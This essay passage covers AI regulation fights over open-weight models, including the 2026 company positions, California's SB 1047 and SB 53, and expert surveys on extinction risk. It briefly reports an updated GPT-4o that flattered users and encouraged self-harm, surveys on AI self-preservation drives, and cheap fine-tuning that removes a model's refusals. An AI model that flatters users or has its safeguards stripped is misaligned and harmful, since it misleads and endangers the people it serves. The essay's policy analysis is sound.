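### The companies divide in 2026

The accusation came back in the summer of 2026, when the closed developers' own models were under government scrutiny. In June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over security concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI then had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

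In July the heads of all three companies LeCun had accused were calling for outside tests of the most powerful models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, to certify companies and countries. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, modeled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might become compulsory.

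Hassabis's plan looks the most open to capture, because the companies would fund their own examiner. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a broadly favourable essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, agreed with the commentator Peter Wildeford that such a body was at heightened risk of capture and could not replace full government action.

Open weights became the main issue once Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this regulatory capture. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, without explaining how the framework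 would work.

On 24 July, Microsoft published an open letter defending open weights, prompted by reports that the administration might ban Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three most prominent absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain the most from a crackdown. For about a day, the companies' positions matched their business interests almost perfectly.

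Then OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, which doesn't fit the simple theory that every closed developer wants open models banned. But OpenAI gave up very little by signing, because it didn't commit to releasing anything. Forlini suspected that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models a company may offer. She thought everyone who opposed the ban had a business interest in preventing it, although some were probably sincere too. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that people need to run open models.

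| Company | Main source of income | Signed the letter | What it wanted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | No | Compulsory tests for all capable models, tighter controls on chips |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Yes, after the first day | International certification, a national framework |
| Google | Mostly closed models at the frontier | Yes, after the first day | An industry-funded standards body |
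| Meta | Advertising | Yes, at the start | Wide access to powerful AI |
| Nvidia | Chips | Yes, at the start | Official support for open models |

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by Amodei that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

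He also asked the government to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. He disputed the letter's claim that open models help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite could well be true in biology.

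Amodei's statement is evidence against the crudest form of capture by design. He argued against a ban that part of the administration already favoured and that would have removed some of his cheapest competitors. But his own proposals would also help Anthropic. Chip controls slow Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on distillation protects the models Anthropic sells from cheap imitation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, called the position defensible in principle but pointed out that it suits a laboratory with plenty of capital.

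Distillation may have divided the companies more sharply than open weights did. The letter's signatories described distillation as a normal technique and wanted action only against unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter. This position was even more surprising from Meta, whose Llama 2 licence had forbidden users to distil the model into a competitor. OpenAI had warned officials about distillation shortly before it signed.

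OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about how strict the tests should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those requirements. Under the stricter bill, Anthropic would have had to pay for the tests and could have been sued. It could probably bear these burdens more easily than a smaller company, so its support for the bill doesn't prove good faith. But a company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have preferred the weaker bill.

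The next day more than a thousand employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the American government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day that presented wide access to AI as protection against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. LeCun had made the same case in 2023, but Zuckerberg made it after his company had kept its newest model closed.

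Amodei's testing rule would formally treat open and closed models alike, but the choice of test could still decide which of them people may use. Suppose an open and a closed model can both help someone make a virus, but refuse when asked. If the examiners only ask, both pass. If they first fine-tune the open model to remove its refusals, as a criminal could, it fails while the closed one passes. This stricter test is more realistic, and it would keep the strongest open models off the market until somebody finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Amodei mentioned early research on such safeguards and said that tests should settle the matter. The government will need experts to design those tests, and most people with that expertise work for the companies whose models would be tested.

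## California's SB 1047

On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. The bill required legislators to decide how to treat models that anyone can alter, two years before Amodei proposed his testing rule. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the bill's most important co-sponsor was a campaign group headed by Dan Hendrycks, who also ran the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it, so anyone could check their predictions about regulation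 against a legal text.

### What the final text required

The final version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the cost threshold would have risen only with inflation. The largest version of Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the law would not have applied to it.

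The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

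1. Protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely, before training began.
2. Write a safety plan, also before training, and publish it with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.
3. Test before release whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
4. Withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
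5. Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules, but no official would have approved models in advance. If a violation had hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent danger, the court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a later violation, in addition to damages.

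Under the bill, harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This was a legal version of marginal risk, and it would have made LeCun's remark that "you can get it from Google" a defence in court. But the information had to be available from sources other than covered models, so a company could not have excused its release by showing that a rival's equally powerful model provided the same information.

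The company also had to explain in its safety plan how its tests accounted for changes people might make to the model after training, including removing safeguards. A company planning to publish the weights could therefore hardly have relied on the model's refusals.

### When somebody alters a released model

The dispute over SB 1047 was about whether a company that publishes a model's weights should answer, along with the attacker, for an attack carried out using the model. For example, a company might spend $200 million on computing power to train a model and then publish the weights. A criminal gang could fine-tune its copy for $200, roughly what Lermen and colleagues paid to remove Llama 2's refusals, and use it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The gang would have broken other laws under any version of the bill.

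The February 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* called any copy of a model a "derivative", however much someone had changed it. It placed the main safety duties on the original model's developer. Before publishing the weights, the developer needed reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. The developer could avoid most of these duties only by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude any dangerous ability, even after further training. The developer would have struggled to defend that certification if $200 of fine-tuning produced a model that could bring down a power grid. A court could also have ordered it to delete the weights, though that would not have affected copies others had already downloaded.

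Under the final version of the bill, the attorney general would have had to show that the company failed to take reasonable care or released the model despite an unreasonable risk. The court would have considered the quality of the company's safety plan, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' plans. If the company lost, it could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation, and the state could also have sought compensation for the $600 million of damage.

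(The final text contains an apparent slip. It counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, so on a literal reading the gang's $200 copy has no category. The drafters almost certainly meant the opposite. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, explained that below $10 million the responsibility stayed with the original developer. Even on the literal reading, the attorney general could have argued that the company's own release had materially enabled the attack.)

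The amendments made a bigger difference for expensive alterations. A business that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the duties itself. Understanding AI put the price of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2024, so 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million. Few businesses would have reached that threshold, which is nearly four-fifths of the computing power Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

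| What the third party does before causing the harm | Responsible under the February version | Responsible under the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $200 on removing refusals | The company, if its safeguards were inadequate | The company, if it failed to take reasonable care |
| Spends $40 million on further training | The company, if its safeguards were inadequate | Mainly the third party, as developer of a new covered model |

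The $10 million rule therefore reassured start-ups that wanted to adapt someone else's model, because it made clear that they had no duties unless they spent that much. It did little to reassure a company deciding whether to publish weights. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the company would nearly always have remained responsible for the misuse that Hinton and Bengio worried about.

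### What the scientists predicted

Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work. The four pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need permission to train or release a model. The bill asked for much less than the licences Bengio had proposed to the US Senate a year earlier.

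The four professors also argued that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. But a company that is sure its model is harmless could still object, because it would have to pay for audits and lawyers and might worry that a jury would disagree. The letter did not mention open models, although much of the opposition was about them.

On 9 September, while the governor was deciding whether to sign the bill, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement urging him to do so. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon bring severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Hinton also signed the statement. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman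 AI, signed it as well. Some of these people were publicly contradicting their employers, which makes their support more informative than a company's own statement.

LeCun wrote that week that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do. He blamed their inexperience, their naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". VentureBeat presented this as a direct reply to Hinton, but the description hardly fits Hinton, a 76-year-old pioneer with no employer, so LeCun was evidently attacking the laboratory staff. In this remark he again objected to their forecasts and did not address what the bill would require.

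LeCun's earlier attacks on the bill were about open models. In June he asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He also predicted that university research on large models would end if open-source AI disappeared. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes a post in which he warned, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

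The text does not support a prediction that sweeping. Start-ups and researchers could have kept using and studying Llama 3.1 and every other model below the threshold. But LeCun's worry about later models was reasonable. Understanding AI wrote that Meta's next generation might well exceed 10²⁶ operations. Meta could not stop strangers from fine-tuning away its safeguards, so a cautious lawyer might have advised the company not to publish the weights at all. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, also predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse, in a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats.

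Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, said that if the law stopped a company from releasing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". But uncertainty about the law could also stop a company, even if its model posed no unreasonable risk. Understanding AI compared the problem to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb. People might use a powerful model to carry out one very costly cyberattack and to prevent many others, and it was unclear whether a court would weigh those benefits when deciding if the risk had been reasonable.

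Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the modern boom in image recognition, made the best-known case against the bill on 6 August. Li (2024) argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* that it would punish the original developer for other people's misuse, which nobody can fully predict. She wrote that a compulsory "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. She thought universities would suffer most because they rely on open models for teaching and research.

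Bengio (2024) replied to Li nine days later in "Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation". He explained that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, an exception the drafters had written for open-source developers. The final text confirms this. The February version was vaguer, referring to copies in the possession of "a person" without saying who, but Understanding AI was already describing the duty as limited to copies the developer controlled before Li's article appeared, so her objection to the kill switch was out of date.

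Her objection about liability was stronger, and Bengio did not really refute it. He described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. For much more advanced open models, he wrote, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He was conceding that the bill would make it harder to release such models, which he thought was right.

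Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's article. Lovely pointed out that Li's article didn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, had recently invested in her start-up.

Other defenders of open models were less hostile to the bill than LeCun. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote to Wiener that they supported responsible development but wanted changes to protect open source. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that making developers more accountable was in line with his organisation's positions, but he was concerned that the bill might also cover models trained by public or charitable bodies.

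### Why most of the big companies opposed it

Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers to oppose the bill. Meta said it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that the federal government should handle serious AI risks because they were a matter of national security. Microsoft was officially neutral, though a lobbyist for the company told Lovely that it also preferred a national law.

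Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to let companies design their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions in August. The final text required "reasonable care" instead of the "reasonable assurance" in an earlier version, and it limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill, though he called the decision "a tough call".

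The leading companies' positions on SB 1047 count against LeCun's claim that they were using fear to get open models restricted. In October 2023 he had named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Less than a year later, the bill, which might have deterred Meta from giving away its strongest models, needed only the governor's signature to become law. If safety rules mainly served the leading companies, most of them should have backed it, but Altman's and Hassabis's companies opposed it, and Amodei's gave it lukewarm support after getting it softened.

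A defender of LeCun can reply that companies seeking regulatory capture want rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, whereas this bill put the heavier burden on the largest firms. It subjected them to audits, possible lawsuits and whistleblower protections, and it exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training, which included nearly all start-ups. OpenAI could oppose all that and still want an expensive federal licence. Calling for a national law also carried little risk while Congress was deadlocked. Meta's opposition is no evidence against LeCun, because Meta had the most to lose from limits on open weights.

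I find this reply convincing about the companies' motives. But if SB 1047 was the wrong kind of rule for incumbents, then Hinton and Bengio were not helping them by supporting it. An investor interviewed by Andreessen Horowitz described the bill as "just blatant regulatory capture", because large companies could afford lawyers to bend its definitions in their favour. Anthropic's success with its amendments shows that this can happen. But those amendments made the bill less burdensome for every covered developer, including any that published weights. The investor's own firm also had a stake in OpenAI.

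### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He gave two main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give people "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

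The two reasons imply different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a broader law, which would have been worse for open developers. Regulating uses, as LeCun and Andrew Ng wanted, makes sense if the danger depends on how people use a model. The first complaint was fair, but critics of the bill had helped cause the problem. The February version also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, however little they cost. Wiener dropped that wording and added the $100 million minimum after developers objected that the law would reach more models as computing became cheaper.

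Newsom did not mention open models. He asked a group of experts led by Li to suggest better rules, and a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a successor that Wiener had also written. It is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish how they plan to deal with catastrophic risks, Fortune (2025) reported. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek fines from companies that don't comply, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

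SB 53 dropped the parts of the earlier bill that most worried open developers: the ban on releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement, and the duty to guard against what strangers do with altered copies. A company can publish the weights of a very powerful model if it has disclosed its safety plan and meets its other duties. In the power grid example, the state could fine the company under SB 53 for failing to publish its plan or report an incident, but not simply because the gang's copy caused the damage. Victims could still try to sue the company for negligence.

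Even the reporting duty is harder to apply to open models, because a company that has published its weights may learn only from the news what the gang did with them.

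## Whether the quarrel divided the field

By the end of 2024 LeCun had argued against Hinton and Bengio over the pause letter, the risk of extinction, open weights and SB 1047. News reports often treated the three as leaders of two camps into which the whole field had split. People mean at least three different things by a split of this kind:

- Opinions move apart, so that fewer people hold moderate views and more hold extreme ones.
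- Separate questions fuse, so that someone's answer to one increasingly predicts their answer to another.
- Trust declines, and people stop believing that their opponents mean what they say.

Researchers' opinions on two questions can become more closely linked without the researchers becoming more divided on either one. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers fear extinction and 40 want companies to withhold the weights of their strongest models. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 16 people hold both. If the same 40 people come to hold both, that number rises to 40, but a pollster who asks only one of the questions still gets 40%.

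Surveys give some evidence about whether opinions moved apart. The evidence for fusion and distrust is mostly anecdotal, and no study isolates the effect of the exchanges between the three scientists. Isolating it would have required questioning the same people before and after October 2023, and comparing those who followed the quarrel with similar people who didn't. Even then, Biden's executive order and the British summit, which came in the same week, could also have changed people's minds.

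### What AI researchers believed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023. It covers 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues had put two of the survey's questions about extinction to a smaller group in 2022, before ChatGPT. Both were about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

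| Cause of the catastrophe | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread, would have risen if researchers had moved towards opposite extremes. It hardly changed over a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The survey came too early to show any lasting effect of the October exchange.

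Most respondents were also hard to place in a camp. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When asked what speed of progress would make them most hopeful, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 38% chose faster and the rest chose the current speed. Only a fifth picked "much slower" or "much faster".

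That October, LeCun had claimed that the vast majority of AI scientists and engineers shared his view of the existential risk debate. He put the risk below that of an asteroid strike. This placed him in the minority among respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey, 58% of whom gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

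Because few people responded to the survey, the worried 58% of respondents make up only about 9% of everyone contacted. If everyone who ignored the survey agreed with LeCun, up to 91% of the field could have been on his side, but there's no reason to think they were anywhere near that uniform.

Some of the other results are closer to LeCun's views. Of eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. About 55% of respondents believed that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

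None of this shows who was right, because the respondents' forecasts can be wrong. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals, but it produced such proofs in 2026, after about three years.

LeCun also claimed that most academics supported open research, with Hinton, Bengio and Russell as the notable exceptions. He may have been right, but the survey results do not cover open weights. They show that many people shared fears from both sides of the argument. Some 73% thought the danger of AI helping groups make threats such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Since the same people rated both dangers, at least 46% must have been seriously concerned about both (73 + 73 − 100). Government control is similar to the corporate control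 LeCun feared, though not the same.

### Two outlooks, or two camps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on the reasons for the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

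Respondents to Field's survey rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that humans could always switch them off. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field called the first outlook "AI as controllable tool" and the second "AI as uncontrollable agent". They are recognisably the positions of LeCun and Bengio, respectively.

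*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's survey as evidence of two polarized camps, which is more than the survey can support. Field found correlations between beliefs, which can exist without two distinct camps. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

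Field suspects that many sceptics haven't met the arguments. Only 21% of respondents were reasonably familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", Bengio's point that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. But the correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). Unfamiliarity doesn't explain LeCun's scepticism, since he had debated the argument with Bengio in Toronto.

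The respondents also read one of four short articles, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions barely changed, whichever article they read. This is weak evidence, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey, but it gives some reason to doubt that a few posts on X changed many experts' minds.

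The public audience for such arguments may differ a lot from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before it began. Researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave an average of 16.2% on a very similar question. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most, and AI had also improved in the two years between the surveys.

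### How extinction and open weights became linked

The factions in AI predate the quarrel over open models. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several competing groups on 31 March, within days of the pause letter. One group, the AI ethics researchers, doesn't fit on either side of the argument between the three laureates. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher forced out of Google (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), complained in Fortune (2023) that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

 

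Several writers objected to dividing people into two sides. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier separated people who worry about far-future dangers from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are already doing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) called the split between those two groups a false binary and listed what they have in common. Neither division is the same as the one between open and closed models.

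Schneier was also one of 1,821 people who signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the autumn of 2023. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Joelle Pineau signed it, as did Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa. Two of the first 82 signatories, Irina Rish and Blake Richards, were researchers at Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

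The signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models, but wrote that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. Bengio did not hold that view either, since he wanted public laboratories and access for licensed researchers. The signatories also admitted to "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". The statement does not deny a risk of extinction, so someone who feared it could have signed in good conscience. A week later Mozilla published the post *A Third Way on AI* (2023).

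The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised the other letter LeCun signed that autumn, which was addressed to Biden. Its supporters were much more alike, and included the heads of the software companies Replit and Shopify and of the French AI developer Mistral. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for most people in the industry, whom he called "the silent majority", according to the Press Herald. LeCun had used almost the same phrase in his October appeal.

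The letter's defenders argued both that reporting requirements would hurt small companies and open-source developers and that the fears behind the requirements were exaggerated. Ng told the same newspaper that talk of extinction gave governments an excuse to pass regulations, and that he regretted not opposing it more strongly. A person can believe the first argument without the second, but by November 2023 people often heard them together.

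The letter also falsely claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding how AI models reach their conclusions. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed it, later said he had not proofread the letter. He and Casado both conceded that the claim was wrong.

In March 2024 the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued about open-source AI on X, and their exchange separates the two questions more clearly than the scientists' did. Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, praised the company. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source", and Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

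This sounds like Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons, but Khosla was worried about losing an economic and technological war with China, as Confino (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. He did not want AI development to slow down, because he thought enemy countries were a far bigger danger. Andreessen answered that if AI were like the Manhattan Project, OpenAI would need armed guards and security clearances, but he assumed that Chinese spies were already downloading its research every night. He then called the analogy absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

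Elon Musk agreed that a foreign government could easily steal from OpenAI. He had signed the pause letter and would later support SB 1047, yet he had just sued OpenAI, partly for no longer making its work open. LeCun also commented, and distinguished opponents of open source who "invoke military and economic security" from those who "invoke the fantasy of existential risk".

Some connection between the two opinions is simply good reasoning. If a person expects future models to be capable of causing a catastrophe, the fact that nobody can recall their weights is much more alarming. But the connection is loose enough that people with different reasons or forecasts end up in every part of this table:

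| | Relaxed about open weights | Wanted to withhold the most powerful weights |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about extinction or AI takeover | The writer of the 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten | Hinton, Bengio |
| Unworried, or arguing on other grounds | LeCun, Ng | Khosla |

Bengio belongs in his box only for models beyond his proposed threshold, since he did not object to publishing the weaker ones of 2024.

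### Two godfathers against one

Reporters could describe the disagreement simply, because the three prizewinners had divided two to one. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that the extinction statement had more than 350 signatories, including two of the three Turing Award winners but not LeCun. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* made the same comparison. Both reports were accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the field had divided in the same proportions, which three people are far too few to show.

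The habit continued into September 2026. On 15 September, AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) offered a guide to "who's who in the AI wars". Eleven days later NPR published its own guide, Katie McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), which presented a debate among many voices rather than a clash between two sides.

The simpler picture did fit companies in 2026, when fear of advanced AI went together with coolness towards open models. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown, while supporters of open weights were much less keen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the worries "made up". It doesn't follow that the scientists' quarrel linked the two positions, because business interests might have divided the companies in much the same way if the three men had never disagreed.

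Politicians and executives could also hold conflicting views. The Internet Governance Project (2026) described one story in which everyone must slow down to keep control of AI, and another in which America must accelerate to beat China. These stories imply opposite policies, yet many of the most powerful people in AI governance want to believe both.

### Distrust of motives

Evidence of distrust is easy to find but hard to measure. In February 2024 Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, said that parts of Biden's order, including its treatment of open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios (2024). By June, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that everybody claimed to support AI safety but that the term now meant different things to different people. Field noted that online arguments had become tribal, with "doomer" and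 "accelerationist" used as insults.

These examples show that prominent people distrusted each other, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers in general became more suspicious. LeCun's accusations probably added some suspicion, since he had a large audience and the press repeated them widely. But investors were making similar accusations at the same time, and they had their own reasons to dislike the proposed rules.

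People in both supposed camps also distrusted companies, though Ng suspected them of wanting too much regulation and Hinton too little. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, Ng said that leading laboratories were spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Hinton, on the same stage, compared the AI industry to tobacco companies and said that all industries would like to avoid regulation. Buntz (2026) quotes both in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*.

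### Work between the camps

In 2023 LeCun posted a photograph of the three laureates together and said they were still friends. Some people who had taken different sides worked on the same problem, which is more useful evidence of common ground.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors. Bengio is one of them, along with Dan Hendrycks, whose campaign group co-sponsored SB 1047, and Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on withholding some models. But they also include Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, Shayne Longpre, who signed the Mozilla statement, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the checklist for marginal risk.

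They say open weights spread power and let outsiders do research. For instance, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent researchers could study a system close to the best available. They say the main danger is that a developer can't withdraw open weights after releasing them, and they illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. It went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

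Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved problems, which concern five ways to make open release safer:

1. Remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.
2. Train the model in a way that makes harmful fine-tuning more difficult.
3. Test it before release by tampering with it, as an attacker would.
4. Give people partial access first, and watch for unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans.
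5. Trace copies and altered versions afterwards, to learn how people are using them.

Partial access is a compromise between LeCun and Bengio because it allows a trial period in which mistakes are reversible, and it can still end in full release. The group writes that somebody with enough data and effort can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this difficult.

The 22 researchers deliberately left policy out of their collaboration, so they did not have to agree on which models a company should refuse to publish or who should decide. This let people who disagreed on those questions work together on making releases safer.

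### LeCun and Bengio since 2025

LeCun left Meta after Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory in 2025 to connect FAIR with the team that built Llama. FAIR was drawn into the laboratory's short-term goals, and there was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. According to the French Tech Journal, LeCun told an audience at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that he remained on good terms with Zuckerberg. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on the world models he had proposed as an alternative to language models. He still insisted that there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models.

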